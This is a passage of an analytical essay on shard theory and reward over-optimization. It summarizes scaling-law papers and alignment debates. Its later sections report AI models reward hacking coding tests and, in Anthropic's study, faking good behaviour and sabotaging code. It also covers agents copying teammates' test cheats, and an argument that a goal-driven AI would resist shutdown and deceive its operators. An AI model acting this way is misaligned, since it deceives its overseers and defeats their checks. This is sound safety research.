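| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4.24 |

The trained generator drafts one plan without grading any, so the optimizer's curse can't arise while it plans. But at b = 2, its plans are worth half of what the training score indicates. It makes much the same errors as a planner that compares plans. Picking the best-scoring of 100 plans from the untrained generator gives an average score of 3.54, of which 1.77 is error. A generator with b set to 1.77 drafts single plans with the same averages.

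Moving the value into the generator prevents the planner from exploiting the same errors twice. If a developer trains a generator with b at 1.77 and then also uses the faulty score to pick the best of 100 of its drafts, the average error doubles to 3.54. The average true value also doubles, so the extra grading still improves the result in this model.

The share of the gain in score that is error depends on the size of the errors. If their standard deviation is half that of the true value, 20% of the gain is error, and if it is twice that of the true value, 80% is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the corresponding result for plans with a given score. The gain divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances. The paper also points out that, on these assumptions, the plans' true value must keep rising as the score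 does.

### When large errors are common

The model is reassuring because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares errors with light and heavy tails. If the errors have a light tail, roughly one where the chance of an error falls fast enough as its size grows, then loosening the KL penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. If the errors have a heavy tail, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while being worth no more than the model they started from.

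Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so one plan in a trillion has an error above a million. A generator could learn to draft such a plan once in a thousand times and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by more than a thousand points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Because the errors are independent of true value, the plans would be no better on average. If the generator instead drafted a plan with an error above a trillion once in a million times, its average score would rise by more than a million points, at a KL divergence of about 0.00004. A stricter KL penalty therefore helps little, because the generator can still raise its score enormously with almost no divergence.

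The same trick is hopeless with normally distributed errors, because drafting a plan with an error above a million one time in a thousand would need a KL divergence of around 500 million.

The theorem is less alarming than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because a policy that does no better than the original model may also do no worse. But the plans with enormous scores might also be harmful. A generator like the one in the example would look almost unchanged in a short test, yet it would draft about ten overrated plans in 10,000. This requires no search at planning time, so having its values in the generator would not protect the agent.

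To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues adapted a method for searching over text and measured the tails of actual reward models. The results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that heavy-tailed distributions are common, so errors in future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed. Training also can't reward an overrated plan until the agent tries it. An agent that tries 10,000 plans has only a 1% chance of trying one that turns up once in a million. But once the agent finds the plan, repeated rewards can quickly make it common. If each round of training reweights the generator's plans by exp(score), a plan that starts at one in a million and scores one point above the others will account for more than half of the generated plans after 14 rounds.

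### Grading many answers against training on the grade

Gao and colleagues measured what happens to true quality when developers optimize hard for a faulty score. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. Finally, they optimized language models from the GPT-3 family for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

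The experiments used two optimization methods, which match the two sides of the shard theory debate. Best-of-n leaves the generator unchanged and uses the reward model's score to choose among finished answers. Reinforcement learning trains the generator on the score, and the generator then writes a single answer without using the reward model. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

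Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β as constants to be estimated, the change in the gold score was

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

They chose the formula for best-of-n from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. According to that formula, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If the gain peaked at about 150 answers, for instance, it would disappear at about 26 million, where the chosen answer would be no better than a single random one. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

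The formulas don't show that either method is safer. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain, because each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, while best-of-n searches close to the original model. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two. When they compared the methods by the smaller reward model's score instead, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning lagged at first but reached a higher peak in the gold score.

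This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a generator with a built-in value escapes Goodhart's law, and the generator did not escape it. The small advantage at the peak somewhat supports building the value in. But the trained models still learned to write answers that the smaller reward model overrated, even though they had no grader to exploit while writing.

The fall also can't come from independent normal errors alone, since those make optimization less effective but don't make the results worse. Gao and colleagues think that extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, it would learn to favour length, and optimization would push the language model towards answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. They had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have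 preferred short ones. Ruth's choice of restaurants goes wrong in a similar way if good lunches went with comfortable days only until she ran out of places on level ground.

Several other results bear on how developers might limit the damage:

- Larger reward models held up better. β fell smoothly as their size grew.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.
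- A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score that a model could reach at a given KL divergence, although this may depend on the training settings.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but it exploited the reward model no more.

A shard theorist might find the last result encouraging, since a more capable generator did not find more errors. Gao and colleagues advise against relying on it because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they think the trends could break once models can.

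They also worked out the effect of fresh feedback. Suppose developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new reward model before each one. On some simplifying assumptions, the final gold score is higher by β × d × log k than with one round. With four rounds, the gain is 1.39 × β × d. New comparisons can correct a reward model's errors about the strange answers that the latest model writes, but the loss from plain noise remains. This matters for shard theory because the correction happens during training, so a value in the generator goes uncorrected after training stops unless developers resume it.

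### Over-optimization with no reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model. They adjust the language model directly, making it more likely to write the answers that people preferred and less likely to write the ones they rejected. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues tested whether these methods over-optimize too. With no reward model to measure against, they recorded how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset.

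The win rate rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted it well, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Rafailov's team also added a correction that discourages long answers. The correction changed how win rates varied with KL divergence but didn't stop the over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

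These experiments trained the generator directly on preferences, with no separate grader at any stage of training. That is about as close as an engineer can get to having values shape the plans, yet the generator still learned the wrong thing from the preferences when training went far enough. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, so the exact point at which quality peaked is uncertain. Its bias toward certain answers might have hidden part of the decline, but is unlikely to have caused it.

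### How much a set of judgments can support

A newer result puts a limit on what any generator can gain from a given amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a large pool of possible answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A learner sees M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move a KL divergence of at most K from the original policy. A fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given request. The average gain in true quality can then be no higher than either of two ceilings:

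σ × √(2K) and σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

The table for the simple model agrees with the first ceiling. The last column shows that a perfect score reaches √(2K) in every row, and a score with errors as large as the true value reaches 71% of that.

The second ceiling arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The learner gets no information about any others, so at most it can find the best of those 2M that suit the request. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases, for the same reason that the optimizer's curse grows slowly. If all the answers are relevant to every request, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

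The proof makes no assumption about how the policy works inside, so the ceilings apply equally to a planner that drafts a hundred answers and grades them and to one whose learned values steer every word. Neither can learn more about what people want than the feedback contained. This is consistent with shard theory, but it means that steering can't make up for poor feedback.

To test the second ceiling, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests from one fixed language model, then optimized by best-of-n and by exponential tilting, which reweights those answers the way an ideal run of penalized reinforcement learning would. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest true quality that either method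 reached before over-optimization set in.

For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting. A straight line in M explained only 57% and 56%. The curve also fit, though less closely, for larger reward models and when simulated noise in the judge's choices flipped a third of the labels. The data for the smallest model were not enough to distinguish √(log M) from log M, so the exact formula is less certain than the strongly diminishing returns to M.

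Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons they have. A hundred times as many comparisons justifies about 4.6 more units of KL divergence, and going beyond that risks optimizing for the reward model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues reweighted answers instead of training a policy, so their experiments test how much optimization a score can support, but not what else a generator might learn during real training.

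### When a model learns to cheat

A generator can pick up much more than the error in the score. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing the task, in some of the coding environments the company uses to train its products. They first taught a model about ways to cheat the automatic tests, through either training documents or its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests, and the model learned to cheat.

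It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It faked good behaviour, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code, including code for the researchers' own project. Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it worked as an agent.

This is close to Shah's almost-value-child, except that the resulting value was much further from the intended one. The reward overrated one kind of behaviour, and the model learned something broader than "pass this test by any means". The experiment is weaker evidence about how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat.

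One of the remedies counts in favour of Turner and Foster. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but it stopped generalizing to other kinds of misbehaviour. The model exploited the same flaw in the score in the same way, yet it learned different values. Shard theorists would expect this, because in their account training strengthens the thoughts that led to a reward, and "I am allowed to do this" is a different thought from "I am getting away with this". A flawed reward therefore doesn't determine which value an agent will learn, and developers may be able to influence that even when they can't remove the flaw.

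### Which failures go and which stay

| Failure | With the value built into the generator |
|---|---|
| The agent studies its grader to find plans that it overrates | Goes, unless training has taught the agent to care about the score itself |
| The agent overrates a plan because it compared many | Shrinks with fewer comparisons, and goes if it drafts only one plan |
| A planner exploits the training score's errors again when it plans | Goes, if it doesn't use the same score as a grader |
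| Training rewards behaviour that the score overrates | Stays |
| The agent learns a slightly different value and pursues it well | Stays |
| The generator drafts a bad plan that a separate grader would have caught | Gets worse |

The last row shows the drawback of having no separate grader. A developer could add one that learned from different evidence, so that its errors are independent of the errors in training. In the simple model, suppose such a grader picks the best of 100 drafts from the generator with b at 2. The average true value rises from 2 to 3.77, the same as if the training score were used to pick. But the error from training stays at 2 instead of growing to 3.77, and the new grader adds a separate error of 1.77. The total error is the same, but the developer doesn't have to rely on either score as far outside the range in which people checked it. The experiments found most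 of the damage outside that range, so two moderate errors are probably safer than one large one.

Turner and Shah drew different lessons for research. Turner thought that people who pictured AI systems as grader-optimizers would waste their time building graders that nothing could fool instead of studying how each reward changes a network. Shah replied that methods such as debate would still be useful for instilling values directly, because they help trainers notice when an agent is developing a value they didn't intend. Turner agreed that such methods would produce agents with direct goals. The over-optimization experiments support Shah on the need for good judgment during training, since the models went wrong even with no grader present when they wrote their answers. The coding experiment also supports Turner, because changing how the model understood a reward helped more than the reward's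 accuracy alone would explain.

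## Does value-steered planning hold up in new situations and as agents grow more capable?

An agent keeps meeting new situations after its training ends, and as it becomes more capable it comes up with new plans. Turner thinks a value can survive both changes if the agent can think about its own thinking.

### Choosing what to think about

In Turner's example, an agent that wants diamonds could think up a plan to simulate a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. If the agent worked through this plan in detail, the simulated AI would trick it into believing that the plan makes lots of diamonds. Turner gives an argument in four steps for why the agent will leave the plan alone:

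1. The agent's world model covers its own mind, so it can predict where a line of thought will lead.
2. Its active values steer what it thinks about next, as they steer its other decisions.
3. The agent compares looking for plans that involve simulated superintelligences with improving its method for making diamonds. It predicts that the first would leave it fooled and with few diamonds.
4. It works on its method and never examines the plan that would have fooled it.

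In Turner's example, the agent would rate the plan at the largest whole number the computer can store if it worked through it, but it rates the idea of working through the plan at −1. It rates the idea first, so it never works through the plan or reaches the enormous rating. The agent is therefore protected by an evaluation too, one it applies to a line of thought before following it.

The agent also has to foresee the danger. In an invented example, the true values of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent judges these plans correctly. One plan in 100,000 is a trap that looks better than any ordinary plan but loses 1,000 points.

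| Plans examined | Average value of the best ordinary plan | Average loss to traps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10.0 | −6.7 |

An agent that knows how common traps are does best to stop after examining about 40 plans. An agent that believes traps are a hundred times rarer than they are will examine about 2,700, which exposes it to an average loss of about 27 points. Both agents want equally to avoid fooling themselves, but the second has misjudged its own reliability.

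Turner admits that he has no satisfying pseudocode for a planner that reflects in this way. He notes that people do reflect this way, and speculates that training in varied and changing conditions will commonly lead AI systems to do so too.

### Designing an AI that doesn't work against you

A similar idea appears in *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The principle is that people should design an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off-switch, for example, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. They may still cut the AI off from the Internet, but only as a fallback, much as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor they don't expect to melt down.

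One argument is that everything inside a computer happens because somebody chose to run a program, so an AI that looks for a way out and finds none is still running a search its designers should not have started. To contain the AI, they would also have to think of every escape route before it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), proposes asking what would happen if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If the result would be terrible, only the AI's ignorance and weakness were keeping people safe.

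Evaluation-child breaks the principle within his own mind, because his planning searches for flaws in his model of his mother. Turner's diamond agent has no such search. But the principle is about the AI and its operators, and Turner's argument covers only whether the agent works against itself. The diamond agent avoids fooling itself because it predicts that doing so would lead to fewer diamonds. It can also predict fewer diamonds if someone switches it off, so the same reasoning could lead it to deceive its operators.

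Arbital describes how hard this difficulty is to remove. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off, so a clever enough search for ways to fetch coffee will include ways to stay on. If the designers make the AI value having a shutdown button, it will still want nobody to press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, it will want people not to want to press it. Arbital calls how to follow the principle a "major open problem".

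### An evaluator that distrusts itself

One reader told Turner that considering more plans makes a person more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to do something terrible. The reader suggested managing how widely to search and improving the evaluation process. Vivek Hebbar asked what "improve" could mean here, since the person can rely only on their own evaluations.

Hebbar responded by supposing that the agent is loyal to some ideal standard, such as what it would want after long reflection, and that its evaluator is a rough approximation of that standard. The agent then uses its evaluator to rate the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever I rate highest". The evaluator accounts for its own mistakes and for the fact that a wide search would find the worst of them. It therefore gives the plan a low rating, because the plan would do badly by the ideal standard.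 For the same reason, it would give a high rating to a plan to replace itself with a better evaluator.

Turner didn't accept that people have an ideal standard in addition to their shards. He thinks shards account for a person's most reflective judgments as well as their reflexes. The reader who had raised the subject also doubted it, because they had no idea what their own ideal would be and had tried to judge better long before reading about such ideals on a blog. Another commenter suggested the more modest standard of how good a plan seems afterwards. Someone who expects to like coffee but finds it disgusting learns that their earlier evaluation was wrong. An agent can learn this way only from mistakes that it survives and recognises.

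Hebbar's agent has a grader, yet it refuses to search widely for much the same reason as Turner's diamond agent. An agent with a grader can therefore use the reflective defence, but only if it cares about something other than the grader's output. Evaluation-child would rate a wide search very highly, because the search would find him the highest marks.

### How pure does a diamond have to be?

Shah tested the argument by imagining an AI that already has the intended value and runs fleets of diamond factories. The AI thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones, and it isn't sure how much impurity a stone can contain and still count as a diamond. At that scale even a 0.001% efficiency gain matters a great deal, so the AI studies its concept of a diamond to find out. Shah said one could describe this as the search for efficiency probing the AI's value for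 errors while the AI spends effort defending that value, and he asked how this differed from the problem with grader-optimizers.

Foster replied that the wish to make diamonds also guides the AI's thoughts about its concept of a diamond. If it predicts that relaxing the standard today will eventually lead it to fill the universe with things it now considers clearly not diamonds, it won't relax the standard. It might look for ways to save that don't carry this risk, or accept 99.9% purity only after finding a way to bind itself to that limit. Foster guessed, with low confidence, that the AI would end up tolerating roughly as much impurity as there was in the diamonds it first learned the concept from.

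The limit matters because small concessions add up. Suppose the stones start with 0.1% impurity and each new process allows 1.1 times as much impurity as the last. After 73 changes, no diamond would be left. An AI that compares each batch with the previous one might approve every change, whereas one that compares each batch with the original stones would stop early. Training on ordinary diamonds could produce either habit, since both would lead to the same decisions on almost all of those stones.

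Shah agreed that a reflective agent with a diamond value would try to avoid such errors, but he expected a reflective grader-optimizer to take similar care. His example was Bill, who wants only to believe that he has made lots of diamonds. Bill could put electrodes in his brain to create that belief, but he might study neuroscience first because he worries that the person enjoying the belief afterwards wouldn't be him. Foster conceded that he had overstated his claim that grader-optimizers work against themselves, because an agent has no inner conflict if no part of it cares whether the grader is right. He still expected such an agent to use its self-knowledge to exploit its grader's predictions. Bill's caution serves his own goal but doesn't help anyone who wanted him to make diamonds.

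### Does getting smarter bring the curse back?

Turner wrote an imaginary exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The imaginary Soares suspects Turner of hiding the hard part of the problem in a less obvious place. He asks whether an AI that keeps improving itself will in effect consider more and more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. The imaginary Soares replies that the AI still has to solve the alignment problem for its successors.

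Turner gives him the last word, with the serious point that an agent can want to keep its values through an upgrade and not know how. Foster noted elsewhere that an AI that needs successors can avoid much of the risk by running exact copies of itself, or lightly retrained ones. Exact copies can get more work done, but they don't make any one agent more capable, so an agent that wants to become much smarter would still have to risk changing its values.

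The real Soares made a different criticism in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He expected training on diamonds to produce a mixture of goals, including some about glittering things, being near diamonds, understanding the world, or using memory efficiently. How those goals change when the agent reflects on them would depend heavily on how it resolves conflicts between them. For example, many people could drop a nuclear bomb but couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another. On reflection, one person might decide to care about distant victims as much as nearby ones, and another might decide to care less about both. The stronger feeling doesn't always win. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it may end up siding with the unease.

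Turner replied that an agent that makes decisions mainly by how many diamonds they lead to would reject any new set of goals that leads to fewer diamonds. He said this depends on the diamond shard being strong when the agent reconciles its values. Soares doubted that it would be, so Turner's reply explains how a dominant value could defend itself but not how it would become dominant.

Turner also expects trouble when the strengths of shards change. The reader who had worried about a slightly stronger candy shard expected sudden shifts in behaviour. Turner agreed that these will happen and called them a key source of danger. He thinks many other changes are harmless, and he wants to understand how to tell the harmless changes from the dangerous ones.

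### The island and the haunted house

Thane Ruthenis doubted that shards could cope with unfamiliar places. Suppose value-child's school closes during a pandemic and he goes to live with his grandmother on a tropical island, away from the classroom where he learned to work hard. He can hear the sea, his grandmother bakes cakes and never scolds him, and he can always put off the recorded lectures. If his diligence consists of habits tied to school, he may waste weeks until new ones form. If he has "working hard" as an explicit goal, he can predict on the first day what will distract him and make a rule against it.

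Ruthenis's second example is someone who hates spiders and bets that they can sleep in a haunted house. Because they never picture the house in detail, they don't think of spiders, and their shard against spiders is never activated. They wake up with a spider on their nose. Someone who knows they want to avoid spiders can decide in advance to check every plan for spiders.

Foster answered that the explicit goal doesn't replace the learned influences, because something learned must lead value-child to adopt the goal, keep it in mind and act on it. Similarly, a person can learn to check plans for spiders, but without an aversion to spiders they will notice that the house is full of them and carry on with the plan. Foster thinks value-child is as much under the influence of his shards on the island as he was at school.

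Ruthenis cited Byrnes's example of ordering a cake while nauseous, in which a person plans for a desire they don't currently feel. This suggested to Ruthenis that a mature mind has a system that works from a model of the mind's urges, even when those urges are inactive. Foster saw no division between this system and ordinary shards, because he pictured one large network whose parts all drive one another.

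Foster's account fits the Anthropic experiment on stated principles, in which the model's behaviour slipped back when researchers removed the internal representations of words like "honest". The explicit value worked there through representations that training had built. But Ruthenis is right about the haunted house. A shard can't steer someone away from a danger they never think of, much as players in the train yard missed a harmless sacrifice, apparently because they didn't think of it. A deliberate check can catch what the person would otherwise miss, whatever causes them to make it.

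### From many values to one goal

Ruthenis's larger worry is about what an agent does once its values are explicit. The essay *Value Formation* describes the process in stages:

1. The agent starts with many learned rules of thumb, whose workings it can't inspect.
2. Training then gives it a general ability to search for solutions to problems stated in terms of its world model.
3. The agent applies this ability to itself. It observes when its rules become active, imagines other cases, and works out what each rule seems to be for.
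4. It combines these purposes into fewer and more general goals.

Several pressures encourage the last stage. Conflicting rules waste effort, a long list of rules takes time to consult, and general goals still apply where familiar cues are missing. The essay's example is a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. He concludes that he really values things that signal high status, and would then happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

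Ruthenis sees a danger in the general goal replacing the particular ones. A kind person who dislikes killing and likes cheering people up might combine these values into a theory that permits killing for the greater good. An AI with a shard for keeping humans around might decide that the shard serves a more abstract purpose that doesn't require humans. Shard theorists say that the idea of maximizing a shard is a type error, but Ruthenis argues that an agent can maximize the explicit goal it derives from one. Goodhart's law would then fully apply again.

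The outcome also depends on the order of events. Suppose someone enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them but panics when one is near. If they grow up where spiders are rare, they may conclude that they like spiders. After moving to a country full of them, they may decide that they like spiders from a distance. Someone who had all three reactions from the start might instead find spiders mildly interesting and mostly unpleasant. The essay allows that some rules may persist by blocking certain thoughts, as when a person refuses any reasoning that leads to hating their friends.

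Foster thought that such a collapse into one goal was possible but unlikely. He guessed that few children with values like "don't kill" and "be a good friend" abandon them when they adopt a moral theory as adults, and that many wear the theory as "attire" and go on deciding as before. He also argued that a person who values time with their family has little reason to spend years working out an exact ranking of all possible worlds. Ruthenis replied that some people do take their conclusions seriously and that a superintelligence would too.

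Ruthenis's first three stages are compatible with shard theory. The dispute is over whether an agent's existing values would let the fourth stage run to completion. Neither side offered data on how often reflection overturns people's values, and such data would be an uncertain guide to a mind that can examine itself far more thoroughly than people can.

### How do shards become an agent?

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI alignment, thinks shard theorists have neglected this question. He complained that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis because, taken literally, it restates a common assumption among machine-learning researchers that neural networks are collections of heuristics. He was interested in how simple rules combine into larger units, and how those combine into still larger ones that pursue goals more and more consistently. Marvin Minsky had described intelligence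 similarly in his book *The Society of Mind*. Ngo thinks ordinary moral feelings about other people's welfare can grow into something that reasons like a committed utilitarian. He thought shard theorists were so keen to reject the idea of a perfectly rational agent that they ignored how rational agents come about.

Turner answered that he hadn't ignored the question and had written about it once in some detail. He added that researchers who call a network a set of heuristics usually mean many shallow statistical rules side by side, whereas he is interested in rules that interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

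Ngo's criticism bears on whether steering lasts. If shards combine into an agent that searches hard for one outcome, how the system planned early on reveals little about how it will plan in the end. In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor had expected a more agentic shard to take control eventually, then noticed that Chan's summary lists such a takeover among the theory's own assumptions. This left the contributor unsure whether shard theory is meant to describe only an intermediate stage. If it is, its claim about planning could hold for today's systems but not for the more capable ones that worry its critics.

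### Agents that cheat in company

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how capable agents behave among unfamiliar agents, running 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and report any problem they couldn't complete. Agents could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

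In the team experiments, agents could read a file showing what their teammates had submitted. In most conditions, the file labelled code that passed the tests "accepted" and other code "rejected". The table gives results from several of the experiments for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
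| Record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Alone, with a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat, and an honest teammate warns against it | 82% |

The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every row. Shard theorists expect learned influences to depend on context in this way. The drawback is that a good influence may not appear in a new setting. Here, tests of a lone agent would have suggested that this model rarely cheats.

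Vaid considers two explanations. The cheat may have shown agents a method, or the label may have led them to believe that cheating was allowed. The first adds an option to what the agent considers, and the second changes how it evaluates an option. In support of the first, showing lone agents a working cheat with no source raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. In support of the second, the sentence about acceptance raised cheating to 44% without showing any cheat, and adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

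The change mostly lasted only as long as the conversation. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem spread from neighbour to neighbour, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The experiments changed the agents' context but not their trained weights, so they don't test whether values drift as an agent learns.

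They are also limited evidence about deployed systems, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

Unlike the OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The cheat was in the record, so the model's good behaviour can't have depended on never thinking of it. An agent that is safe only because it rarely thinks of harmful plans loses that protection when a teammate shows it one.
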